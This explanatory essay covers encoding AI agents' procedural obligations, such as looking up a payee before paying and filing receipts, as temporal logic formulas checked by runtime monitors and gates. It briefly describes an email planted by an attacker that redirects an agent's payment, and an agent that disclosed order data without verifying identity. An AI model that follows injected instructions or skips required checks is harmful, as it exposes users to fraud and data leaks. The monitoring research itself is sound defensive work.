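# Procedural obligations for AI agents, written and monitored as temporal properties

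## What a procedural obligation is

A procedural obligation is a rule about what must happen before, after or between the actions of an AI agent. Examples are "look up the payee before paying" and "file a receipt after every payment". Whether an agent has kept such a rule depends on the order and completeness of a whole run, so inspecting one action is not enough to tell. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have written such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order in time. Programs can check these formulas against a record of what a system did. Since about 2025, several research groups have applied this method to agents built on large language models (LLMs).

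*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes a tool-using agent as a model that selects which functions to call, with what arguments and in what order. These functions, or tools, may read a mailbox, query a database or send money. After each call, the tool returns a result to the model, which then proposes the next call. This repeats until the run ends.

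The trace is the ordered record of such a run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Kekatos and colleagues also include the messages between user and agent but leave out the model's internal reasoning, so their rules constrain only what the agent visibly does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the state of the tools, such as which customer owns an order, because the calls and their results do not always reveal it.

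Consider an agent that pays suppliers. One of its runs leaves this trace:

| Position | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | lookup(A) |
| 2 | 09:03 | pay(A) |
| 3 | 09:10 | lookup(B) |
| 4 | 09:40 | B's bank details change |
| 5 | 09:41 | pay(B) |
| 6 | 09:45 | pay(A) |
| 7 | 09:50 | receipt(A) |
| 8 | – | done |

The call lookup(A) retrieves payee A's account details. It is a verification step, meaning the agent's own act of checking a fact. The call receipt(A) files a receipt for a payment to A, and the call done ends the run. Position 4 is the only one that records a change made outside the agent, and it appears in the trace only because another system logged it. Real traces often contain less information than this one. Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of recorded agent runs and found no real timestamps and no structured record of state changes in any of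 them.

### Per-call rules, prerequisites and duties

Many guardrails for agents use per-call rules, which allow or forbid a tool call based only on that call and its arguments. For example, a guardrail can enforce "No transfers above 1,000" by comparing the amount with 1,000. Kekatos and colleagues list some typical per-call rules, such as a ceiling on transfers or a list of the tools that a given task may use. They place *AgentSpec* (2025) in this rule-based tradition. Each rule in the AgentSpec language combines a triggering event, conditions to test and a sequence of enforcement functions that run when the agent breaks the rule.

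A prerequisite requires something to happen before the agent takes an action. For example, the retail policy in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before it proceeds with any task. Kamath and colleagues report a test in which a customer asked to return a digital camera and supplied an order number. The agent was running under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to judge the agent's output. The agent fetched the order details and disclosed them without confirming the customer's identity. Fetching order details is a routine part of the job, but the agent should have done the identity check first.

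A duty requires that something happen before the run ends. For example, a payment opens a duty to file a receipt, which stays open until the agent files one. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use a travel-booking manual that contains both a prerequisite and a duty. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it must eventually make the requested booking, a duty that is open from the start. They point out that the prerequisite is not enough by itself, because an agent could check the distance and then stop without breaking any rule about order. Written policies often mix types of rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a refund policy that requires prior approval and caps the amount.

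In the payment run, the agent looked up each payee before first paying them, at positions 1 and 3. The change at position 4 raises the question of whether the lookup of B still counted a minute later. The receipt at position 7 comes after both payments to A. There is no receipt for B, so the agent violated the obligation by calling done at position 8 with a duty unfulfilled.

None of this is visible in pay(B) alone. The record at position 5 holds a tool name, a payee and perhaps an amount, say 400, which is under the limit. If position 3 were deleted, the agent would have paid B without any lookup and broken the prerequisite, but the record of pay(B) would be identical. A rule that depends only on the call must return the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Similarly, if receipt(B) were inserted at 09:48, the agent would have met its duty towards B, but position 5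 would be unchanged.

Whether a payment is fraudulent can depend on the steps that came before it. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in which an agent reads an inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice and the transaction history contains the supplier's account number. In the other run, an attacker has planted a payment request in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. The account numbers differ, but telling which one is trustworthy requires knowing what the earlier lookup returned. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that agents' obligations "are rarely broken by any one action".

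Checking the final outcome does not help much either. Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. In one run, the agent searches the repository and reads the relevant file before answering. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory, without retrieving anything. A grader who sees only the answers gives both full marks, although the second agent would be wrong if the repository differed from the model's memory.

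### Monitors and gates

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". For a procedural obligation, the verdict is satisfied, violated or undecided. The monitor needs the undecided verdict because it may check the obligation while the run is still in progress. At 09:03, for example, the agent has paid A but filed no receipt, so it is too early to report the obligation as either violated or satisfied.

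A monitor can work online, during the run, or offline, on a finished recording. In both cases it only detects violations. Leucker and Schallhart distinguish detection from intervention. For agents, the gate intervenes, using the monitor's verdict to allow or block a proposed call. Kamath and colleagues describe the basic method, which is to append the proposed call to the trace so far and check whether the extended trace still complies. If the agent proposed pay(C) after position 3, the extended trace would contain a payment to C but no lookup of C, and the gate could block the call before any money moved.

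The field that studies monitors is called runtime verification. In that name, "verification" means the monitor's check of the run, not the agent's step of looking up an account.

### The temporal operators in words

The basic language for these rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single sequence of events. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if", LTL has operators that refer to other positions in the sequence. Five of these operators are enough to express most procedural obligations.

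- **Always**: the condition holds at this position and at every later one. *Always, a payment is at most 1,000.* With this operator a per-call rule becomes a temporal formula too.
- **Eventually**: the condition holds now or at some later position. *After pay(A) at position 2, the agent eventually files receipt(A).* It does so at position 7.
- **Once**: the condition holds now or held at some earlier position. *At pay(B), the agent has once called lookup(B).* This is true because of position 3.
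- **Since**: one event happened in the past, and another condition has held ever since. *B's details have stayed the same since lookup(B).* At position 5 this is false because of position 4.
- **Weak until**: one condition holds up to the moment when another event happens, and if that event never happens, the condition holds throughout. *No pay(A) until lookup(A).*

Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that ordinary "until" also requires the awaited event to occur, whereas weak until does not. An agent that never looks up A and never pays A therefore satisfies the last example. This is right for a prerequisite, which forbids paying too early but does not require payment. Anand and colleagues write their distance rule this way, so that booking is forbidden until the distance check happens, and forbidden forever if it never does.

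The payment rule also has a backward-looking version: always, if the agent pays a payee, then it has once looked up that payee. Both versions accept the same runs. The backward-looking version is convenient for a gate, because the gate can check it using only what happened before the agent proposed the payment. The receipt rule has to be forward-looking: always, if the agent pays a payee, then it eventually files a receipt for that payee.

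### The stored-flag objection

A gate can enforce a prerequisite without temporal logic. It stores one variable, looked_up, which starts as false and becomes true when the agent calls lookup. The per-call rule "forbid pay while looked_up is false" then enforces the order, and it still inspects only the pending call and one stored value.

This is true, and proponents of temporal logic accept it. Kekatos and colleagues write that a rule engine with memory can encode such a check, given enough custom code. A monitor is also a program with memory. Xiao and colleagues turn each of their formulas into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events arrive, and an automaton with two states is little more than a flag. People still disagree about who should write the code that keeps track of state, and who can tell whether it is right.

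The payment run shows how that code grows. A single flag turns true at position 1 and would then allow a payment to anybody, so the engineer replaces it with a set of payees the agent has looked up. If a change of bank details should cancel a lookup, the event at position 4 has to remove B from the set. Receipts need a second set. Each payment adds a payee to it, each receipt removes one, and a rule forbids done while anyone is left in it. Each step is easy, but the policy is now spread across several updates in different places, and an auditor has to work it out from the code. The formula is one sentence long, and software generates the bookkeeping from it.

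*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) argues for a temporal language from experience in hardware design, where engineers without one had to write counters and state machines by hand, and the resulting code was often delicate and error-prone. A complete state machine also tends to over-specify, because it must define what happens at every step, including steps the policy doesn't cover. Bartocci and colleagues add that two formulas, one for a traffic light's normal behaviour and one for emergencies, can be joined with an "or" and an "if", while merging two automata for the same purpose can produce something very hard to read. But they also note that a directly executable specification, such as a state machine, usually has a simpler monitoring algorithm.

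There is some evidence that formulas are reusable. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same obligations through three monitoring engines, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu, on 483 recorded attacks, and all three flagged the same 347. A formula's meaning doesn't depend on the program that checks it, so one engine can replace another. Hand-written flags have no such independent meaning unless someone separately writes down what they are supposed to do.

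The flag is probably the better choice for one rule in one application, since two lines of code are also easy to audit and a formula is clear only to readers who know the notation. Anand and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts found it difficult to formalize written requirements. The case for formulas gets stronger as rules multiply, interact and move between applications.

Duties fit the per-call view less well. When the agent proposes the payment at 09:03, the gate has no stored value that shows whether the agent will file a receipt at 09:50, so it cannot check the duty then. Xiao and colleagues treat the obligation as pending after its trigger and count it as failed only if the session ends without the required response. Elkoussy and Perez likewise leave such rules to the offline check after the run. Anand and colleagues run the test at the done call, which their gate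 blocks while any duty is open. A hand-written set of outstanding receipts could support the same test, but the engineer has to see that the test belongs at the done call, far from the payment that created the duty. Some policy languages cannot express duties at all. Xiao and colleagues give the example of FORGE, a policy system for groups of agents, whose rules can require a past condition but not a follow-up action.

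### Where the approach came from

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted a logic of tense to reasoning about software. Earlier work on program correctness had concentrated on programs that start, compute a result and stop. An operating system is supposed to keep running, so Pnueli proposed describing its correctness by properties that always hold and events that eventually follow others. His main example, that the system eventually grants every request, has the same form as the receipt rule.

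Researchers first used such formulas mainly to prove properties of all possible executions of a system model. Runtime verification checks only the run that takes place. Leucker and Schallhart note that it therefore also works on black-box systems, for which nobody has a model. Bartocci and colleagues date the community that calls itself runtime verification to a 2001 workshop.

Business-process research has also produced similar formulas. In *DECLARE*, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented a system for loosely structured work, in which an organisation states constraints on the order of activities and leaves the rest to its staff. In *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues then monitored such constraints while the process was running. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as the direct motivation for their language.

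Researchers proposed temporal rules for software agents well before those agents used language models. In *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues proposed rules for agents written as logic programs. One rule forbids an agent from dropping an unachieved goal before the goal's deadline. They wanted to check the rules at run time because a proof completed before deployment would have to be repeated each time an agent learned something new.

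## Writing obligations as temporal formulas

Pnueli designed his logic for systems that run forever, but an agent's run ends. This difference matters most for duties. If a receipt is still missing when a run ends, the duty has failed, whereas on an endless run the receipt might still arrive, so the duty can never be said to have definitely failed. Rules for agents therefore need a version of LTL for finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives the standard account.

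### Truth at a position

A formula is true or false at each position of a trace. Take a trace with positions 1 to n. The atomic proposition pay(A) is true at position i if the event there is a payment to A. "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings, and "if X then Y", written X → Y, is true whenever X is false. Three temporal operators need definitions of their own:

- *next X* is true at i if position i + 1 exists and X is true there.
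- *X until Y* is true at i if Y is true at some position j from i onwards, and X is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- *X since Y* is true at i if Y is true at some position j no later than i, and X is true at every position after j, up to and including i.

The other operators are abbreviations. *Eventually X* stands for "true until X" and *once X* for "true since X". *Always X* stands for "not eventually not X", and *X weak-until Y* for "(X until Y) or always X". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. De Giacomo and Vardi define only the forward-looking operators, so the clause for "since" follows *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022), a survey of the DECLARE language.

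Some formulas mean something different on finite traces. On an endless run, "always eventually lookup" requires the agent to keep looking things up forever. On a finite run, it only requires the last event to be a lookup, because at the last position "eventually" can only refer to that position. If every run ends with done, no run can satisfy the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that placing "always" and "eventually" directly next to each other is never useful on finite traces. With an "if" in between, as in the receipt rule, the combination keeps its ordinary meaning.

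Duties that trigger each other can also accidentally rule out the events they govern. Suppose one rule requires a balance check after every payment, and another requires a payment after every balance check. An endless run could satisfy both by alternating the two events, but a finite run can satisfy them only by containing neither, since whichever came last would leave a duty open. Di Ciccio and Montali call an event dead when the rules are consistent but no compliant run contains it.

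### The prerequisite and the duty

The two main rules for the payment agent are:

> Prerequisite: for every payee p, always (pay(p) → once lookup(p))
>
> Duty: for every payee p, always (pay(p) → eventually receipt(p))

To evaluate them on the example trace, take each payment and search backwards for a lookup and forwards for a receipt.

| Payment | Earlier lookup of the same payee | Later receipt for the same payee |
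|---|---|---|
| pay(A), position 2 | position 1 | position 7 |
| pay(B), position 5 | position 3 | none |
| pay(A), position 6 | position 1 | position 7 |

At every other position the "if" part is false, so both implications are true there. Every payment meets the prerequisite, so the trace satisfies it. The duty is false at position 5 because the receipt for B is still outstanding when the agent calls done. This makes "always" false for payee B, so the trace violates the rule. The duty would also be false for A if it were evaluated on the first two events alone, so a monitor reports an open duty as undecided while the run continues.

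The table also shows how permissive the formulas are. The lookup at position 1 permits both payments to A and any number of later ones. The change to B's details at position 4 has no effect, because "once" has no expiry. The next section deals with time limits and with changes since the lookup. The single receipt at position 7 satisfies the duty for both payments to A. Di Ciccio and Montali make this easier to see with an equivalent form of the duty, in which either the agent never pays or it files some receipt after which it makes no further payment.

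If the policy requires a new lookup for each payment, the formula has to be stronger. DECLARE has a template for this, called alternate precedence. With *previous X* meaning that X was true one position earlier, it reads:

> always (pay(p) → previous (not pay(p) since lookup(p)))

At position 6 this is false. Going back from position 5, the payment at position 2 comes before the search reaches the lookup at position 1. The corresponding template for duties, alternate response, requires a receipt before the next payment to the same payee:

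> always (pay(p) → next (not pay(p) until receipt(p)))

The example trace violates this as well, because the agent paid A twice before filing anything. But the template also rejects a run with two payments followed by two receipts, which many accountants would accept. An English rule such as "file a receipt for every payment" doesn't specify which formula the engineer should choose.

### Two ways to write the prerequisite

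The previous section mentioned a forward-looking version of the prerequisite, "not pay(p) weak-until lookup(p)". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, lists precedence in this form. The proof that the versions agree has two cases.

If the trace contains no lookup of p, weak until requires "not pay(p)" at every position. The backward-looking version also forbids every payment to p, because no lookup comes before it. If the first lookup of p is at position k, weak until forbids payments to p before k and permits them from k onwards. The backward-looking version does the same, since "once lookup(p)" is false before k and true from k onwards. The two versions therefore accept the same traces.

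This argument evaluates both formulas from position 1. At position 6 of the example, "not pay(A) weak-until lookup(A)" is false, because the agent is paying A and weak-until ignores the earlier lookup. "Once lookup(A)" is true there because it does count earlier positions. Moving the weak-until formula inside a larger rule may therefore change its meaning.

Anand and colleagues use both styles in MENTOR and note that "once" adds no expressive power to LTL. It mainly makes formulas shorter. A two-step prerequisite, that the agent look up the payee and then obtain approval before paying, is written "always (pay(p) → once (approve(p) and once lookup(p)))". For the same rule, the forward-looking formula in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* needs an "eventually", a "next" and two "untils".

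### Keeping the payee in the formula

The variable p provides the object binding, so the lookup must concern the same payee as the payment. Without p, the prerequisite becomes "always (pay → once lookup)", and the lookup of A at position 1 would allow the payment to B, which is the same flaw as with the single stored flag.

The example trace shows why the duty needs p. Without p, the duty becomes "always (pay → eventually receipt)". The trace satisfies this formula because the receipt for A at position 7 follows all three payments, even though the agent never filed anything for B.

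For a prohibition, the error has the opposite effect and makes the rule too strict. Anand and colleagues consider a travel rule that bans flights on short routes. If the formula omits the route, one short trip bars the agent from flying on any route.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the binding so that their monitoring rules work across many applications. In one recorded run that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, an agent searches a database, reads a record, confirms a deletion and deletes something. Their generic rules keep only the type of each risky action or approval and the run number. The monitor therefore receives an approval followed by a destructive action, both in run 395, and raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if the agent had obtained approval for one file and deleted another. The study's more specific rules restore the payee or recipient from the recorded call.

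If a formula uses p for the payee in two calls, somebody has to define which part of each call identifies the payee. In MENTOR, a rule for each tool computes a key from the call's arguments or its result. The program ignores case and surrounding spaces when it compares keys, so "Acme Ltd" matches "ACME LTD" but not "Acme Limited". An agent that looked up "Acme Ltd" and paid "Acme Limited" would appear to have skipped the lookup. A call can also identify several objects. If an agent pays a batch of suppliers in one call, each supplier needs a separate check.

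Checking a condition "for every payee" also requires a list of payees, which Elkoussy and Perez obtain from the trace. A function they call a domain extractor collects the relevant objects, and the program substitutes each one into the formula and checks each resulting formula separately. For the example trace, the extractor returns A and B, so the prerequisite becomes one formula about A and one about B.

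A rule can miss violations if the extractor collects the wrong items. Suppose the extractor collects payees from the lookups instead of the payments. If the agent pays C without ever looking C up, the check produces no formula about C and misses the worst violation. An empty list also makes every "for all" rule true. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this with a rule that every file or function named in an agent's answer must appear in something the agent had read. Answers such as "I don't know" satisfied the rule because they named nothing.

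A rule with an "if" can have the same effect without any list. A run in which the agent pays nobody satisfies both the prerequisite and the duty. Di Ciccio and Montali therefore also record each rule's activation (here a payment) and its target (here the lookup or the receipt). The example trace activates the prerequisite three times. Reporting this number lets a reader distinguish an agent that followed the rule from one that never made a payment.

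### Prohibitions, chains and counts

The remaining patterns use the same operators. The DECLARE templates grew out of a catalogue of temporal patterns that engineers used to check system models. The table gives versions for a single payee.

| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| After a fraud warning, never pay | always (warning → always not pay) |
| After paying, file a receipt and then archive it | always (pay → eventually (receipt and next eventually archive)) |
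| After paying, file a receipt before closing the account | always (pay → (not close until receipt)) |
| Pay at most once | always (pay → not next eventually pay) |
| Pay at least twice | eventually (pay and next eventually pay) |

The rule about closing the account follows a method in *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, which rewrites the plain duty "eventually receipt" as "true until receipt" and then replaces "true" with whatever must hold in the meantime. The method needs care when the forbidden event is also the trigger. For example, "always (pay → (not pay until receipt))" fails at the position of the payment, because the agent is paying there. The alternate response template avoids this by placing a "next" before the "until".

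"Next" can be too strict elsewhere. DECLARE also has a template that requires one event to come immediately after another. Di Ciccio and Montali use it for a university's admission process, where pre-enrolment directly follows payment of the fee. For a tool-using agent, one harmless database query between the two events would count as a violation, so "eventually" is usually safer.

Counts also need care. In *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the formula for "at most two" describes alternating stretches where P is false and where P is true, so it counts the number of times P becomes true. This works for a state such as "the valve is open", but in a trace of tool calls, five payments in a row form one unbroken stretch and count as one. To count calls, an engineer can nest "next eventually", as in the last row of the table, and write "at most two" as the negation of "at least three".

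Many written rules apply only during part of a run. The catalogue covers this with scopes such as "before R", "after Q" and "after Q until R". Suppose that a payment needs a supervisor's approval while an audit is open:

> always ((open and not close) → (not pay weak-until (approve or close)))

Each time an audit opens, the ban on payments starts again, and it lasts until the supervisor approves or the audit closes. An approval given before the audit doesn't lift the ban. One approval during the audit covers every later payment in it, so a policy that requires approval for each payment needs the alternate precedence template here too.

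### Rules that depend on a result

So far the formulas have mostly concerned which calls the agent makes. Procedures also branch on what a tool returns. In MENTOR's travel manual, the result of the distance check limits the means of transport: the manual forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. For a route from x to y, Anand and colleagues write three formulas, given here in words:

> not (book_train(x, y) or book_flight(x, y)) weak-until check_distance(x, y)
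>
> always (short(x, y) → always not book_flight(x, y))
>
> eventually (train_confirmed(x, y) or flight_confirmed(x, y))

The proposition short(x, y) is true at a distance check that returned less than 500 km for the route from x to y. In one example, a user wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago. The distance check returns 700 km, so the ban on flights never takes effect and the agent may book either a flight or a train. A trip from Toronto to Montreal would need its own check.

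The formulas depend on one another. The flight ban starts only after a distance check returns a short result, so by itself it would permit an agent to book the flight first and check the distance later. The prerequisite prevents this by requiring the check before the booking. On a 300 km route, the ban rules out flying and the duty requires a confirmed booking, so the agent must take the train, even though no single formula contains that instruction.

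The duty refers to confirmed bookings, because a failed attempt leaves the traveller without a ticket. Anand and colleagues state the general principle that a failed call does not by itself discharge an obligation. The same question arises for the payment agent, because lookup(p), as written, is true even if the lookup returned an error. A stricter proposition would require the call to have returned an account.

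Suppose the 300 km route has no trains left. The agent may not fly and may not finish without a booking, so it cannot complete a compliant run. A human clerk would probably report the problem and stop. If the manual allows that, the formula must include it as an alternative, for example "eventually (booking confirmed or request withdrawn)".

Some conditions concern a call's arguments as well as the history. For example, the manual permits business class only when the traveller has an urgent reason and the route has no economy seat left. MENTOR handles this with a separate constraint on the booking call, which requires the history to establish both facts if the class is business. A logical solver checks such constraints, while the temporal formulas handle ordering.

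### The AgentLTL language

AgentLTL is a language that Elkoussy and Perez designed for tool-using agents. Its atomic propositions describe tool calls. Called(t) means that the agent called tool t, CalledWith also requires particular arguments, and CalledWithResult adds a condition on what the tool returned. CalledN compares the number of calls with a given number. Before, After and InOrder describe the order of calls. For anything else, engineers can write an "open predicate", a function that returns true or false. AgentLTL combines these propositions with forward-looking temporal operators and quantifiers over objects in the trace, but it has no "once" or "since" operator.

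The ready-made propositions are convenient, but they differ subtly from the formulas above. Before(lookup, pay) compares only the first lookup with the first payment. In the example trace these are at positions 1 and 2, so the proposition is true, and it would still be true if the agent had never looked up B. The proposition is also false whenever either call is missing, so an agent that looks up A, finds a problem and rightly pays nobody would fail it while satisfying the prerequisite.

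Another difference is that, in the formal definition of AgentLTL, Called(receipt) is true at every position if the agent files a receipt anywhere in the trace. "Always (Called(pay) → eventually Called(receipt))" is therefore true even if the agent files the receipt first and pays afterwards. To require a receipt after payment, an engineer needs an open predicate, which receives the current position and can test the event there. With such predicates for pay(p) and lookup(p), the weak-until formula expresses the prerequisite without a past operator.

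Elkoussy and Perez automatically generate the constraints in their benchmark. A program carries out each task correctly, and they derive six layers of constraints from that reference run.

| Layer | What the constraint checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the prescribed branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2 | Arguments that come directly from the task description | 1.5 |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls, in order | 4 |
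| 4 | The order within pairs of calls, including repeated calls | 3 |
| 5 | How often the agent calls each tool | 3 |
| 6 | Exact arguments, including values computed from earlier results | 1 |

The layers separate different kinds of mistake. For instance, layer 3 allows extra calls between the required ones, but the call count in layer 5 can expose them. Layer 6 has a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong, even if the agent follows the procedure perfectly from then on.

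### What a compliance score hides

AgentLTL turns the verdicts into one number. If each constraint has a positive weight, the compliance score of a run is

> C = 1 − (weight of the violated constraints / total weight)

A run scores 1 if it violated none of the constraints and 0 if it violated all of them. The example uses four constraints on the payment agent, with invented weights, and assumes that every payment was under the limit.

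| Constraint | Weight | Example trace |
|---|---|---|
| Every payee looked up before payment | 4 | satisfied |
| Every payment followed by a receipt | 3 | violated |
| No payment above 1,000 | 2 | satisfied |
| Exactly one call to done | 1 | satisfied |

The total weight is 10 and the violated weight is 3, so C = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the agent had instead skipped the lookup of B and filed both receipts, the score would be 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The scores differ by only 0.1, although the first run has incomplete paperwork and the second may have sent money to a criminal.

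The score also depends on how the engineer divides the rules. In the table, the lookup rule covers all payees at once, so one missing lookup lowers the score as much as a hundred. Suppose instead that an agent pays 100 suppliers and the engineer writes a separate lookup constraint (weight 4) and receipt constraint (weight 3) for each, for a total weight of 700. A run that omits only the fraudulent supplier's lookup scores 1 − 4/700, or about 0.994. A run that looks up every supplier but omits two receipts scores lower, at 1 − 6/700, or about 0.991, even though the first run is the dangerous one.

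Averages over real runs can mislead in a similar way. Without any gate, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 on average in Elkoussy and Perez's tests. It satisfied about 95% of the branch and call-count checks but only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence, so the average is of little use to someone who cares mainly about order.

Larger weights are a partial solution. A single violation pushes the score below one half only if the violated constraint carries more than half of the total weight. At most one constraint can carry that much, so a policy with two safety-critical rules cannot give both this effect. A critical rule therefore needs its own pass-or-fail verdict alongside the score. AgentLTL supports this by reporting the result for each constraint and letting engineers set a severity level separately from the weight. Elkoussy and Perez recommend treating the score as "one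 signal among several rather than a sufficient certification".

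## How long a verification stays valid

At 09:41 the payment agent pays B, 31 minutes after looking up B's account and one minute after B's bank details changed. The prerequisite from the previous section accepts this payment, because "once" has no expiry. Most accountants would call the lookup stale, meaning it was correct when made but no longer justifies the payment. Some might object to the lookup's age and others to the later change in bank details, and these objections lead to different formulas.

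### Four readings of "verified before paying"

The phrase has at least four reasonable readings. For every payee p:

> Ever verified: always (pay(p) → once lookup(p))
>
> Recently verified: always (pay(p) → once[0, 30 min] lookup(p))
>
> Unchanged since verification: always (pay(p) → (not changed(p) since lookup(p)))
>
> Verified for this payment: always (pay(p) → previous (not pay(p) since lookup(p)))

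The proposition changed(p) is true when p's bank details change, which happens to B at position 4. The interval after "once" limits how far back the lookup may lie. The last formula is the alternate precedence template from the previous section. On the example trace, the verdicts are:

| Reading | pay(A), position 2 | pay(B), position 5 | pay(A), position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever verified | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
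| Recently verified | satisfied (3 minutes) | violated (31 minutes) | violated (45 minutes) |
| Unchanged since verification | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Verified for this payment | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

No two rows are the same, even though the trace has only three payments. An engineer given the English phrase therefore has to ask what the check is for.

"Ever verified" suits facts that don't change, such as a customer's date of birth, and steps an organisation takes only once, such as having a new supplier sign its terms.

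"Recently verified" is useful when a fact can change without leaving an event in the trace. The time limit reduces the risk of acting on outdated information but doesn't remove it. If B's details had changed at 09:11 and the agent had paid at 09:15, the formula would have accepted the payment. The formula also rejects the 09:45 payment to A, although nothing about A has changed, and at a gate this would be a false block. If the verification step is a database query, the agent can repeat it in a second, but if it is a phone call to the supplier, a short limit adds a lot of work.

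"Unchanged since verification" comes closest to what a payer cares about. It rejects the payment to B and accepts both payments to A. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody logging the change. If position 4 is missing from the trace, "not changed(B)" is true at every position and the formula accepts the payment. The monitor's output is then identical to its output for a run in which B's details stayed the same, so the failure is silent. An engineer who isn't sure that every change reaches the log can add a time limit:

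> always (pay(p) → (not changed(p) since[0, 30 min] lookup(p)))

A logged change now cancels the lookup immediately, and an unlogged one can do harm for at most 30 minutes after the lookup.

"Verified for this payment" stops one check from licensing several actions. It does little to ensure that the check is fresh. It accepts the payment to B despite the change, because the agent had made no other payment to B since the lookup. The restriction matters most when the verification step is an approval, since a supervisor who approves one transfer of 400 has not approved two. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) enforces the same idea with an expiring, single-use reservation. The approval service issues the reservation for one exact action, and the service that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same operation.

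### Time limits in the logic

The interval in "once[0, 30 min]" comes from metric temporal logic, which extends LTL with limits on the time between events. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) also has variables for objects such as payees. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) add an interval I to the past operators for traces in which each event has a timestamp. *X since[I] Y* means *X since Y* with the added requirement that the time from the event where Y is true to the current event lies in I. The interval limits "once" in the same way, and *previous[I] X* requires the time since the preceding event to lie in I. Leaving out the interval allows any amount of time. Monitoring tools use similar notation. In *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of agents, ONCE[0,3600] means that an event occurred in the last hour,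 with the interval given in seconds.

These operators contain several traps. "Since" includes the current position, so without "previous" the formula for "verified for this payment" would reject every payment.

The position of the time limit matters too. Suppose a policy requires a new lookup for each payment and also a maximum age of 30 minutes. The obvious formula is "previous (not pay(p) since[0, 30 min] lookup(p))". But "previous" moves the evaluation back to the preceding event. For the payment to B, that is position 4, at 09:40, when the lookup was exactly 30 minutes old. The formula therefore accepts a lookup that is 31 minutes old when the agent pays. If the lookup were the last event before the payment, the formula would measure its age at the lookup itself, as zero, and a lookup from last week would pass. The limit has to apply at the payment:

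> always (pay(p) → (once[0, 30 min] lookup(p) and previous (not pay(p) since lookup(p))))

The two sides of "since" are also easy to swap. The syntax table in *Maris* explains "φ since ψ" as ψ having held since φ was true, which is the reverse of what the operator means. An engineer who followed that explanation would write "lookup(p) since not changed(p)". Bank details don't change at the moment of a payment, so "not changed(p)" is true at the current position and there are no later positions to check. The formula therefore accepts every payment, even to payees the agent has never looked up.

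Time limits can also give duties a deadline. Hublet and colleagues use the example of a system that must notify a user within 30 days of processing the user's data. The same pattern requires a receipt within an hour of each payment:

> always not (not receipt(p) since(60 min, ∞) pay(p))

The round bracket means "more than 60 minutes". The formula refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate it at each event without waiting for later ones. However, the monitor can miss a violation because it evaluates the formula only when an event arrives. Suppose that after the payment to B nothing happened until the agent filed B's receipt at 11:00, after the hour had passed. The monitor had no event at which to detect the missing receipt, and at 11:00 the receipt is there, so the monitor reports no violation. Sending the monitor a clock event every minute solves this.

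An organisation may want to change a limit while the agent is running. Hublet and colleagues study when a monitor can switch to a new policy using only what it has already stored. Shortening the notification deadline from 30 days to 15 is always possible, because the monitor already tracks the time since the processing. Lengthening a window for lookups may not be possible. A monitor with a 30-minute window can discard older lookups to save memory. If it has, it cannot apply a new 60-minute limit to a lookup made 40 minutes ago.

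### Timed policies in MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues tested time limits in MonPoly on logs they wrote themselves, because the recorded agent runs lack timestamps. Under three of their policies, elapsed time alone can change the verdict on an identical action.

| Policy | Log, with times in hours | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Export data only with consent from the last 24 hours | consent 0, export 12, export 48, consent 50, export 60 | export at 48 |
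| Execute a command only with authorisation from the last 8 hours | authorisation 0, execute 6, execute 40, authorisation 44, execute 48 | execute at 40 |
| Operate a device at most twice in any 6 hours | operate 0, 2, 5, 30, 33, 40 | operate at 5 |

The first policy is written for MonPoly as a formula that describes a violation, `export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))`. The prose version of the policy requires consent less than 24 hours old, whereas the interval [0,24] also allows consent exactly 24 hours old. The log has no such case, but the difference might matter legally.

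The same study includes an invented building-control log of 20 events, 13 of which are actions that a policy covers. MonPoly flagged the six violations and none of the seven compliant actions. One rule, which has the same form as "unchanged since verification", permits a temperature setting above 28 only if maintenance mode has been switched on and not switched off since. Another permits a compressor to start only if a damper was opened within the previous three hours. One violation was a compressor start four hours after the damper opened.

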